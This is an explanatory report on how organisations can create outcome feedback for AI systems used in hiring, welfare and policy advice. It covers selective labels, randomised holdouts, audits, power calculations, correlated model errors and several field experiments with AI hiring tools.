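# Creating outcome feedback for AI decisions in hiring, welfare and policy advice

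## Why do some AI decisions get so little outcome feedback?

Outcome feedback is information about how a decision turned out, which the decision-maker can use to correct later decisions. Organisations now use AI systems in many decisions for which this information is scarce. A fault in such a system can last for years, and the organisation's own records may show no sign of it.

Three uses of AI show the difficulty of getting outcome feedback. An employer uses a system to read job applications and choose whom to interview. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies use AI for hiring. A welfare agency uses a system to flag benefit claims that look wrong, or lets it stop payments outright. A ministry asks a system whether to raise the minimum wage and gets a recommendation with reasons.

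Code, by contrast, can often be checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's book on how developers train language models (AI systems that produce text), gives the example of a request for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. Short checks called unit tests run the function and compare its results with known values, such as 55 for an input of 10. If every test passes, the model receives a reward of 1, and if any fails it receives 0. Developers can run the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, each time adjusting the model towards the answers that passed. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of training works only where a rule can check the answer, and that it does not extend naturally to law, business or economics. Hiring has the same problem, because no unit test can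 check whether an employer was right to turn down an accountant.

Hiring, welfare and policy advice are slow-feedback domains, where results arrive late, are known for only some cases, or have no clear link to any one decision.

### Delay, unseen outcomes and uncertain cause

The most obvious obstacle is delay. An employer may need a year to learn whether a recruit performs well. The effect of a higher minimum wage on employment may take several years to show, by which time the ministry has probably replaced the system that gave the advice. Organisations that cannot wait measure something earlier instead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) calls this a proxy outcome and warns that it can differ from the outcome that matters. For example, evaluators of one widely used health-care algorithm measured patients' need by the cost of their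 care, although Black patients typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs.

Some outcomes are never observed, however long one waits. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns about repayment only on the loans it makes. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the employer hires the 100 whom its AI system ranks highest, and 80 of them do well. The employer would record an 80% success rate whether 50 or 700 of the other 900 applicants would have done well.

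Any evaluation that relies on those records has the same gap because, as D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data come from the decision system one hopes to improve. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that measuring accuracy only from observed outcomes may overstate it where it matters most. For instance, if the people a court denied bail would not have reoffended, the court's data would not show it.

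Even a prompt, visible outcome can also mislead when its cause is uncertain. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. A milder version of this problem occurs in hiring when people with high test scores also get the best mentors, and the employer credits the test for success that may be due to the mentoring.

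The effects of national policy are even harder to isolate. If employment falls after a minimum-wage rise, the cause may be the rise, a recession, or a change in interest rates in the same year. Liu, Raji and colleagues make a similar observation about American courts, where tools that score defendants' risk of reoffending often arrived alongside wider reforms of prosecution. This makes it hard to tell how much of any fall in the jail population the tools caused.

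### Recoverable, never-realised and single-branch outcomes

How far anyone can overcome these obstacles depends on whether the decision affects the outcome. Liu, Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two parables. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with and without it, but will see only one of these outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls the first kind of case decision-independent and the second decision-dependent.

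An agency can usually find out later whether a claimant was eligible for a benefit. She either met the rules at the time or did not, whatever the agency decided, and an investigator can check by examining payslips and tenancy records and interviewing her. Investigations may be expensive, and investigators make mistakes.

This holds only for whether the decision was correct under the rules. How losing the payment affected the claimant, such as whether she found work sooner or fell behind with the rent, does depend on the decision, and inspecting her file can't show how she would have lived with the money. One benefit decision can therefore have both a recoverable outcome and a decision-dependent one, and an agency that has checked its error rate may know nothing about the harm or good it does.

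When an employer rejects an applicant, she never does the job, so there is no performance to measure. Her later success elsewhere is at best a hint of how she would have done, since it concerns a different job under a different manager. The employer can instead hire other people like her and see how they perform.

For many policies even that is impossible, because there is only one case to observe. If a country raises its minimum wage, no one can observe what the next five years would have been like there under the old wage. Such an outcome is single-branch, meaning that events take one of several possible paths and the others are never seen. Some policies can be tested on many cases, though. If a ministry can try a job-training scheme in forty towns and leave forty others as they are, it can use each group to estimate what would have happened in the other, and the problem becomes much more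 like the employer's.

The missing piece in all the decision-dependent cases is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the decision been different. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the classic account of it. For any one person, write Y(1) for the result if the person gets some treatment, such as a job or a benefit, and Y(0) for the result if the person does not. The effect of the treatment on that person is

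Y(1) − Y(0).

The effect of a decision is the difference between the outcome that followed it and the outcome that would have followed a different decision. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the difference can't be observed either. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two general ways around it.

One way to estimate what would have happened otherwise is to assume that conditions would have stayed the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A ministry makes a similar assumption, with much less justification, when it compares employment after the wage rise with employment before it or in a neighbouring country, and it cannot prove that assumption from the data.

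The statistical approach estimates the average effect over a population rather than the effect on one individual. The average effect equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). People who got the treatment provide evidence about the first average, and those who didn't get it provide evidence about the second. An employer with thousands of applicants can use this approach, but a ministry with only one country cannot.

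### Randomisation, power and bias

The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Applicants whom an AI system accepted differ from those it refused in everything the system took into account, so comparing them reveals little about the system's mistakes. Randomisation, or assigning cases by lot, solves this. If an employer uses a lottery to hire some of the people the system would refuse, they differ from those who stay refused only by chance, so their performance is evidence about the whole refused group.

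A lottery can also determine which cases get AI advice, while a person still makes every decision. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, define the effect of an AI aid as the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. They discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score only in cases with an even case number, which works much like a coin toss. They worry that a judge who sees the score in half of her cases may ignore it to stay consistent, and might well behave differently if she saw it in every case, so a partial trial can give a wrong estimate of the effect of full adoption.

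Luck alone makes any two groups differ a little, and small groups differ by more. Statistical power is the chance that a test of a given size detects an effect that is really there. It rises with the number of cases and with the size of the effect, and it falls when results vary a lot for other reasons. An employer who hires six people by lottery and finds nothing amiss has learnt very little, since so small a test would probably have missed even a serious fault. (How many cases are enough is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer is often inconveniently large.)

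However, more cases do not correct every kind of mistake. Suppose an AI system's score for an applicant is wrong by b + e. The e is a scattered mistake, too high for some people and too low for others, that averages zero in the long run. The b is a systematic bias that pushes the scores of everyone in a group the same way, such as everyone with a two-year gap in their employment history. Over n applicants in that group, the average error is b plus the average of the e's. If the scattered mistakes are independent of one another, their average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but b does not change. Hogarth and colleagues similarly argue that when people's experience differs systematically from what they have to judge, more experience might not help. For example, adding more records of hired employees adds no information about the applicants who were refused.

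### Why a shared error does not average out

Different employers used to make different mistakes, which gave applicants some protection. Bone and colleagues describe discrimination before language models as highly uneven from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one firm unfairly rejected might still get a fair chance at another. A shared error is a mistake that recurs wherever the same AI model, or one with the same fault, makes the decision. In the notation above, firms with different faults have different values of b, which may partly cancel across the labour market, but firms that use the same model have the same b.

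Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms rank applicants independently at random, the chance that none of them interviews a given applicant is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same model with one fixed ranking, they interview the same quarter, and the other 75% get no interviews. When each firm drew a language model at random from a mixed set, around 20% of applicants still got no interviews.

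Some of those people will have been weak candidates whom any sensible reader would reject, so the 20% doesn't measure errors. To study errors, Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from a different supplier therefore gives less protection against repeated errors than it might seem to.

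When firms all make the same error, they also lose the evidence that would reveal it. If firms judge applicants differently, someone rejected by one may do well at another, where her success could be noticed. If they all reject her, the mistake would not show up even in the pooled records of every firm in the country. It's less clear that applicants as a whole lose when firms judge alike. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that about as many people get hired in the end, and that those who receive offers have more employers to choose from.

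### How to produce the missing evidence

Where outcome feedback does not arise on its own, someone has to create it. An organisation can do this with a randomised holdout or a random audit. In a randomised holdout, it withholds or overrides the AI's decision in a randomly chosen share of cases and compares the results. A holdout that accepts some people the AI would refuse is called a random pass-through. In a random audit, investigators select decisions at random and fully establish whether each was correct.

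Long-term follow-up means tracking people or places for years after the decision. It often uses a surrogate outcome, which is an early measurement that researchers use to estimate a much later result. In a correspondence audit, researchers send matched fictitious applications that differ in one trait, such as the name, and compare the replies. They usually measure the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive first reply.

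Finally, in a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers refund every bet unless a stated decision goes ahead. If people bet on employment in one market for "the minimum wage rises" and another for "it stays the same", the two prices give forecasts for both options, including the one not chosen. These are still forecasts rather than observed outcomes, and the decision can distort them by revealing information about the outcome (decision selection bias).

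| Method | What varies | What it measures | How soon the result arrives | Which obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Whether the AI's verdict takes effect, by lot | Difference in average results between the groups | As late as the outcome itself, often months or years | Unseen outcomes; uncertain cause |
| Random audit | Which decisions get a full investigation, by lot | Share of decisions that were wrong | When the investigation ends | Unseen outcomes, if they are recoverable |
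| Long-term follow-up | Nothing, unless a lottery made the original decisions | Results years later, or a surrogate outcome in the meantime | Years; sooner with a surrogate outcome | Delay; uncertain cause only in combination with a lottery |
| Correspondence audit | One trait in otherwise matched applications | Callback gap | As soon as employers reply | Uncertain cause, for the reply only; it avoids delay because the reply is the result |
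| Conditional prediction market | The decision on which the bets depend | Traders' forecasts of the outcome under each option | Prices form before the decision; bets settle when the outcome arrives | Delay; unseen outcomes, as far as a forecast can replace them |

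## How does a randomised holdout reveal an AI's mistakes?

A randomised holdout produces outcomes that the AI system's own decisions would have hidden. What an organisation learns depends on which step of the process it randomises. An employer can hide the AI's scores from a random half of its recruiters to find out whether the scores help them. It can also hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom the AI rejected, to see whether they could do the job.

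### Five ways to use a lottery

The broadest design withholds the AI from some decision-makers altogether. A welfare agency with 60 caseworkers might pick 30 at random to see the AI's recommendation on every claim, while the other 30 never see it. If the agency also assigns claims to caseworkers at random, the difference in results is the effect of giving caseworkers the AI, which the agency needs to know before it buys the system. The difference doesn't show which recommendations were wrong, because it depends on both the quality of the advice and how caseworkers used it. The agency is also comparing only 60 people, however many claims they handle, so a few unusually strict caseworkers in one group could distort the result.

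Withholding the advice in some cases avoids that problem. Each caseworker sees the recommendation on half of her claims, so the agency can compare her decisions with and without it. The Dane County trial, in which a judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases, worked this way. The design measures only the narrower effect of the advice on a single case when the same person gets it in some cases and not in others.

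In a variant of the holdout, reviewers get advice in every case, and chance decides which advice they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, where reviewers saw one of two scores that disagreed about the applicant. Showing reviewers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two scores were far apart. The reviewers seem to have treated the score as one input among many. If staff mostly ignore an AI's advice, withholding it changes little, so the advice could be wrong quite often without affecting the holdout's result.

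Random pass-through tests the AI's refusals by showing how people it would have refused perform. An organisation can also limit the lottery to people near the cut-off, which statisticians call a tie-breaker design. Suppose an employer normally accepts applicants who score 70 or more, but draws lots among everyone between 65 and 75. If the people at 66 do as well as the people at 74, the score predicts little about performance in that range. The employer takes less risk than with a full pass-through, because the only extra people it accepts are ones it nearly accepted anyway. However, this design provides no evidence about an applicant who scored 20. If the AI wrongly gives very low scores to everyone with a gap in their employment history, none of them will be entered, so the lottery can't reveal the mistake.

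A random audit suits recoverable outcomes, such as whether a claimant met the rules. Investigations are expensive, so an agency will be tempted to check only the cases where the AI was unsure. If the AI was confidently wrong about a whole class of claimants, the agency might then never check any of them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sets out an algorithm that orders a check when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. It also gives every case a small chance of a check, called the exploration probability, however confident the AI is.

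### From 180 people to 9,000

Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 job applications, accepts 1,000 people and refuses 9,000. The employer then runs a lottery that gives each refused applicant a 2% chance of a job anyway, and hires 180 of them. A year later, 54 of the 180 are doing well, a success rate of 30%.

Each applicant the tool refused had a 0.02 chance of being admitted anyway, so each one admitted represents 1/0.02 = 50 refused applicants. The 54 who succeeded therefore represent 54 × 50 = 2,700 people whom the tool refused but who would have done well in the job. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, divides each observed result by the chance of observing it.

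Another draw of 180 names would have produced a slightly different number of successes. The standard error of a success rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7/180), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the success rate is 30%, give or take 7 points. The number of people wrongly refused is probably between 2,100 and 3,300.

The employer could not have hired all 2,700, since it had only 1,000 places. To judge the tool, the employer has to compare the 30% with the success rate of the people the tool accepted. If 70% of them did well, the tool is useful, even though it refused most of the good candidates. If only 30% did, the tool was no better than choosing candidates at random.

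The employer can give applicants different odds, provided it records them. Suppose 1,000 of the refused applicants scored just below the cut-off and get a 10% chance, while the other 8,000 get a 1% chance. The lottery still admits 180 people, 100 from near the cut-off and 80 from further down. If 50 of the 100 and 16 of the 80 do well, the raw success rate is 66 out of 180, or 37%. This is too high an estimate for the whole refused group, because people near the cut-off did better and make up more than half of those admitted but only a ninth of those refused. To correct for this, the employer weights each person by the inverse of their odds, which is 10 near the cut-off and 100 further down. The estimate is then that 50 × 10 + 16 × 100 = 2,100 of the 9,000 refused applicants, or 23%, would have done well.

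Uneven odds usually make the overall estimate less precise. Each success from the lower group now counts for 100 people, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 100. The margin of error on the estimate of 2,100 is about 700 people either way, compared with about 560 if the employer had given everyone the same 2% chance. In return, the employer hires fewer people who are likely to fail. Weighting can't make up for excluding some applicants from the lottery altogether, because the employer then learns nothing about them.

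### Does the tool misjudge one group?

An overall estimate can hide a serious fault. An employer that suspects the tool is too harsh on people who trained abroad can look at the applicants the tool refused but the lottery admitted, and compare how often those with foreign and domestic training succeed. If 30% of the foreign-trained group succeed and only 20% of the domestically trained group do, the tool may be turning away too many good applicants who trained abroad.

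To see how many people this takes, call the two true success rates p1 and p2, and write q1 and q2 for the failure rates, so that q = 1 − p. The number needed in each group is

n = 7.84(p1q1 + p2q2)/(p1 − p2)².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where both values are conventional. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%. An employer that wanted more certainty would need larger groups. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

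| True success rates | People admitted by lot, per group | Refused applicants needed, per group, with a 2% lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 | about 3,000 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 | about 14,500 |
| 25% and 30% | about 1,250 | about 62,500 |
| 28% and 30% | about 8,070 | about 400,000 |

The lottery that admitted 180 people gave a fair estimate of the tool's overall failure rate, but it is too small to compare the rates for foreign-trained and other applicants. If each group had 90 people and the true failure rates were 20% and 30%, the employer would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. The chance would be lower if foreign-trained applicants were a small minority.

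A small employer has no realistic chance of collecting enough cases. If it gets 200 applications a year and the tool refuses 180, a 2% lottery would admit three or four of the refused applicants a year. Collecting the 580 people needed to tell 20% from 30% would then take about 160 years. A 20% lottery would shorten this to 16 years, by which time the employer would presumably have replaced the tool several times.

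Even a clear difference in success rates doesn't prove bias. The refused applicants with foreign training may mostly have scored just under the cut-off, while the other refused applicants scored far below it. The foreign-trained group would then succeed more often even if the tool had scored everyone correctly. The employer should therefore compare people with similar scores, which is easiest with a lottery among applicants who scored near the cut-off. This comparison divides the sample further, so the holdout needs even more people.

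### What pooling would require

Employers that use the same tool share its errors, so they can pool their data to find them. About 160 employers of the size just described could collect in one year the data that one would need 160 years to collect.

For their results to be comparable, employers would have to test the same version of the same model, with the same instructions and a similar cut-off. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the results before and after the update may reflect different faults. The employers would also need one definition of success. "Still in the job after twelve months" is easy to apply everywhere, whereas managers may disagree about what counts as "good". Finally, each employer would have to record the odds it gave each person in the lottery and group applicants in the same way.

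Adding together results from different employers can make a bias appear where none exists. Suppose two employers each hire 100 applicants at random. At the first, 90 of them trained abroad, and 40% of recruits do well, wherever they trained. At the second, only 10 trained abroad, and 20% of recruits do well, again wherever they trained. In the combined figures, 38% of foreign-trained recruits do well but only 22% of the others, although there is no gap between the groups at either employer. Analysts should therefore calculate the gap within each employer first and then average the gaps.

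This also helps protect privacy, because employers don't need to share any applications. They can just report how many people the lottery admitted, and how many of those succeeded, for each group and each level of odds. The vendor could easily collect these counts because it knows all its customers, but it has little incentive to find faults in its own product.

Pooling employers' results reveals only the mistakes they share, because the other employers' results dilute a mistake caused by one employer's settings. Employers that use different models could also pool their results, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their errors. But if only some of the models have a fault, the average gap is smaller and the pool must be larger to detect it.

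### Lotteries that favour people in need

Many welfare agencies use a predictive model to rank people by need, give the service to those at the top, and never learn whether it helps. A conventional randomised trial would show whether it does, but everyone would have equal odds, so some of the people who need help most would be refused it. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for a compromise in which everyone enters a lottery but people with greater need get better odds.

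Write p for a person's chance of getting the service. When an agency estimates the average effect of the service, each person adds to the uncertainty in proportion to

1/p + 1/(1 − p).

This equals 4 when the chance is 50%, about 11 when it is 90%, and about 101 when it is 99%. The agency can therefore raise a very needy person's chance from 50% to 90% with a moderate loss of precision, but raising it from 90% to 99% loses far more. Wilder and Welle's method finds the chances that minimise the average of this quantity, subject to a budget and a minimum level of service to people in need. The resulting chances follow an S-shaped curve, small for people with low need, large for people with high need, and rising most steeply in between. Because the agency sets these chances, it can use them to weight the results and get an unbiased estimate.

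Wilder and Welle tested the method on records from the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One dataset covered 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance, and the other 76,052 people released from jail. For each person, a model predicted the risk of a bad outcome, such as a return to jail within a year. The researchers then assumed that a service would cut that risk by a tenth, and calculated how many people the county would need to detect the effect with 80% power.

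The measure of targeting was the share of people heading for a bad outcome who would be offered the service. The method achieved 90% of the best possible targeting while needing about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a conventional trial. Regression discontinuity, an alternative that uses no lottery, compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. It needed 4 to 10 times as many people as a conventional trial, because only people close to the cut-off are useful. It also estimates the effect only for those people, so the two methods estimate slightly different effects.

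The effects were simulated and nobody received a service under these odds, so the sample sizes are forecasts, though other assumptions about the effect gave generally similar results. The method is most informative about people near the cut-off. Evidence about those with the highest and lowest scores builds up as much as 1.5 times more slowly, which is a drawback when looking for a predictive model's mistakes, since its worst ones may concern people it ranked near the bottom. An agency that wants to learn more about a particular group can adjust the odds, as Wilder and Welle show for people at highest risk.

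### Exploration without a lottery

An employer can also look for missed talent by interviewing the applicants its model is least certain about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm that selects applicants this way and tested it on 88,666 past applications to a large American company. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science, and the company rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone.

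The algorithm starts as an ordinary prediction model. The researchers trained it on people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, so that it could estimate from a CV how likely an applicant was to be hired if interviewed. A standard tool would stop there and select the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploration algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus, so that

score = estimated chance of being hired + α × distinctiveness.

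Distinctiveness measures how far an applicant's details are from the average in the training data, and differences count most in traits that varied little there. The number α sets the weight of the bonus. The researchers used 1.96, which makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence range for the applicant's true chance.

For example, suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance. One has a familiar background and gets a bonus of 2 points, while the other has an unusual one and gets 8. The algorithm selects the second because the model has less data on people like her, so her true chance may be much higher than 10%. Her result is then added to the training data, and the researchers retrained the model after every 100 applicants. As the data includes more people like her, their bonus shrinks. If they do badly, their estimates fall too and the algorithm stops selecting them.

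Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the same number of people to interview from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019.

| Who chooses | Share of those selected who are Black or Hispanic | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard prediction model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. Compared with the recruiters, the standard model selected fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploration algorithm selected more than twice as many, although it had no instruction to increase diversity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration algorithm's data, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.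 Its hiring rate was 5 points lower than the standard model's, and the researchers suggest this may be because it tried less certain candidates.

Neither algorithm actually chose anyone, so the two hiring rates are estimates. The company knew the result only for people its recruiters had interviewed. Li and colleagues therefore used inverse-probability weighting, which gave more weight to interviewed people of the kind the algorithm preferred and recruiters seldom picked. The employer in the example of the 180 recruits had set the odds of selection itself, but here the researchers had to estimate them from the recruiters' past choices. The estimates could be wrong if recruiters had noticed something about applicants that was not in the data.

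The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. This let the researchers check whether recruiters could recognise quality that the data missed. If they could, the applicants selected by strict recruiters should have done better at interview. These applicants did no better than those selected by lenient recruiters, which makes the estimates more credible.

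A more important limit is that the study measured quality by whether the company hired the person, not by how well she did the job. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among hires with ratings or promotion records, both algorithms' scores were mostly positively related to later success, but the researchers caution that this group is small and unrepresentative. If the company's interviewers undervalued some kinds of applicant, an algorithm trained on their decisions would learn to do the same.

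The study also found no sign that the algorithm learned from real applicants over the 16 months, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the short period and the small number of interviews. They saw learning only in a simulation in which they made Black applicants steadily stronger. The exploration algorithm detected the change much sooner than the standard model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so received little data about them.

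An uncertainty bonus also cannot replace a lottery. Applicants with identical details get identical scores, so their details determine whether they are selected, and nobody is picked at random with known odds. The employer gets results for unusual applicants but cannot scale them up to everyone it refused, as it could with the results for the 180, so it would need a small lottery as well.

### When asking about uncertain cases backfires

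Exploration also takes staff time. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that sorts CVs on a national platform for academic jobs in the Netherlands. A hiring committee labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool puts the rest in a suggested reading order, retraining after each label. The committee can press a button to get another CV to label. In the original version, the tool chose the CV the model was least certain about, which was the one closest to the boundary between relevant and irrelevant.

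The researchers simulated this on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant, using a fixed marking scheme to supply the labels that a committee would give in real use. They measured how much of the pile a committee would have to read, including the CVs it labelled, to find 95% of the relevant ones. The committee had to read 65% of the pile with no labels, 69% with 120 labels on randomly chosen CVs, and 82% with 120 labels on uncertain CVs.

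Most of the difference comes from how many relevant CVs the committee found while labelling. It had to find 143 to reach 95% of the relevant CVs. Only about 22 of the 120 uncertain CVs it labelled were relevant, so it still had 121 to find. Even with a perfect reading order, it would have to read at least 241 of the 300 CVs. Random labelling found about 60 relevant CVs. It also produced slightly better rankings, but it missed 3 to 4% of the relevant CVs in a separate test set, while uncertainty-based labelling missed none.

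The exact percentages depend on the artificial pile, and relevant CVs are usually much rarer than they are there. Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless changed the button so that it suggests CVs from across the whole range of scores. However the CVs are chosen, the labels record what a committee thinks of a CV, not whether the person would have been good at the job, so extra labels would not correct a bias that the committee and the model share.

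### Contamination between cases

All these comparisons assume that cases don't affect each other. But cases that get the AI's advice can affect those that don't, and this contamination can bias the result in either direction.

Raji and Liu showed that a trial can mismeasure the effect of an AI's advice if a judge's willingness to follow it depends on how often she gets it. Suppose that following the advice in every case would raise the detention rate by 20 points. A judge who always sees the advice follows it in 80% of the cases where she would otherwise have decided differently, so its effect is 16 points. A judge who sees it in only half her cases gives it less attention and follows it in 60% of such cases, so a trial that withholds it half the time would find an effect of 12 points.

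A trial can also overestimate the effect of the AI's advice. A judge with limited capacity to act on warnings may start to ignore them when she sees too many. She would then follow the advice more readily in a trial, where she sees fewer warnings, than if she got it every day. Raji and Liu also consider a judge who loses trust as she sees the AI make mistakes.

Raji and Liu tried out these ideas with data from the Dane County trial, simulating several judges where the real trial had one. In one simulation, judges ignored the risk score unless they saw it in more than 60% of their cases. Changing how the simulation divided the scores among the judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. They leave it to future work to test whether real judges behave this way.

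The researchers who ran the Dane County trial tested for spillovers between cases and found none that were statistically significant. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected spillovers that depend on the overall share of cases with a score. It checked whether the order of the cases mattered, but a judge who responds to that share will behave much the same in any order.

Staff can also pick up the AI's mistakes. A recruiter who has read a thousand AI scores may have learned to mark down people with career gaps, and may keep doing so when the employer hides the score. Her unaided decisions then contain the AI's mistake, so the comparison shows no difference. The employer can avoid this by starting the holdout before it introduces the tool, or by including recruiters who have never used it.

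A random pass-through is less vulnerable to this, since it measures how people perform in the job rather than what recruiters think of them. But a manager who knows that a new recruit got in by lottery may give her less help or easier work, so it is better if managers don't know. Recruits can also affect one another. If the 180 extra people compete with the regular recruits for a few mentors, both groups may do worse.

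If some decision-makers never see the AI's output and the rest always do, nobody handles both kinds of case, but there are far fewer units to compare. One compromise comes from trials of help for job seekers, in which, as Raji and Liu describe, researchers randomly vary the share of people who get help across local labour markets. An employer could likewise randomly assign recruiters to see the AI's score in a quarter, half or all of their cases. If the score has the same effect in each group, contamination between a recruiter's cases is probably small, and the employer can keep comparing individual cases.

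## What have field experiments with AI hiring tools measured?

A lottery can also compare two whole hiring processes. An employer randomly assigns applicants to a process that uses AI or to its usual one, then compares the people each process selects. Even with tens of thousands of applicants, such a trial can reveal little about how well anyone does the job, because its results depend on what the researchers count as a good hire.

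The possible measures range from those that produce results early to those that take longer but are closer to what the employer wants to know.

| Outcome | Who decides it | Usual wait | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the next interview | The interviewer | Days or weeks | The tool and the interviewer may like the same irrelevant things |
| Gets an offer | The recruiter | Weeks | The recruiter may simply have become more lenient |
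| Starts the job | Mostly the applicant | Weeks or months | People with few other offers are more likely to start |
| Still has the job after a month | The employee and the manager | Months | People may stay because they have nowhere else to go |
| Does the job well | Measured output, or a manager's rating | Months or years | Managers' ratings have biases of their own |

### Passing the next interview

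In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) measured only the lowest level of outcome. They ran two experiments with an AI system that interviews applicants for junior technical jobs. The system asks questions for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task and writes a report that rates each skill from "not familiar" to "senior". Two of the four researchers work at micro1, the company that makes the system.

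The first experiment tested what the AI's report adds to a CV. The researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to the AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. They then randomly assigned these people to two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's CV and an automatic score for it, and the other also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager interviewed all 140 people the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which group had chosen them. Counting no-shows as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

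In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a single job. The researchers sent 25,536 of them to the AI interview, which only a quarter completed, and sent the other 8,957 straight to the recruiters. The recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 of those from the AI group and 12 of those from the other group, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The result of a trial with more than 34,000 applicants therefore depends on seven extra passes among 70 people. When Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random 5,000 times, a gap this large appeared about 15% of the time. Detecting a difference between 34% and 54% takes about 93 finalists per group, by the formula for statistical power given earlier, and the trial had fewer than half that many. The first experiment's result is more certain, but its 95% range still runs from about 1 to 34 percentage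 points.

The AI group also began with nearly three times as many applicants. The best 35 people in a large pool tend to be better than the best 35 in a small one, even if the tool is useless. Aka and colleagues simulated this advantage and found it could account for 4.5 of the 20 points under one assumption about how quality varies, and for none under another.

The benefit may well be real, since both experiments estimated effects in the same direction, and the estimates grew when the researchers adjusted for the finalists' CV scores and other details. But Aka and colleagues accept that the benefit could be much smaller than they estimated. They also expect the system to help less with senior jobs, where CVs already provide more information.

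### How a tool can please the next interviewer

The hiring manager did not know which candidates had come through the AI interview, so she could not deliberately favour them. However, this safeguard does not help if she and the AI judge candidates by the same mistaken criteria.

Suppose half of all applicants talk confidently about technology. Half of these confident talkers would do well in the job, and so would half of the other applicants. The hiring manager likes confident talk and passes 60% of the talkers but only 30% of the others. If recruiters choose finalists without regard to talk, half of the finalists are talkers and 45% of the finalists pass. If the recruiters instead use a tool that favors confident talkers, and 90% of the finalists are talkers, the pass rate rises to 57%, although the finalists are no better at the job.

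If a trial used the manager's judgment as its outcome, those 12 points would count as a success for the tool, regardless of the sample size.

This is an obvious danger for any tool trained on past interview results, such as the one Li and colleagues built in *Hiring as Exploration*. It can also arise without such training, because people and language models may share ideas about what a good answer sounds like. Aka and colleagues had no access to the prompts behind the micro1 ratings, so they could not check how the system produced those ratings.

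Some evidence suggests that the system measures more than style. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had claimed at least one required skill on their CV that the AI rated "not familiar". An independent software developer read 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI in 96% of cases about whether the person had shown the skill. The developer was stricter than the AI in all seven cases where they disagreed.

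This makes it less likely that candidates got good reports just by talking confidently. But the developer and the AI judged the same answers, so their agreement shows that the AI graded the interview sensibly. It doesn't show that people who do well in a short interview go on to write good software.

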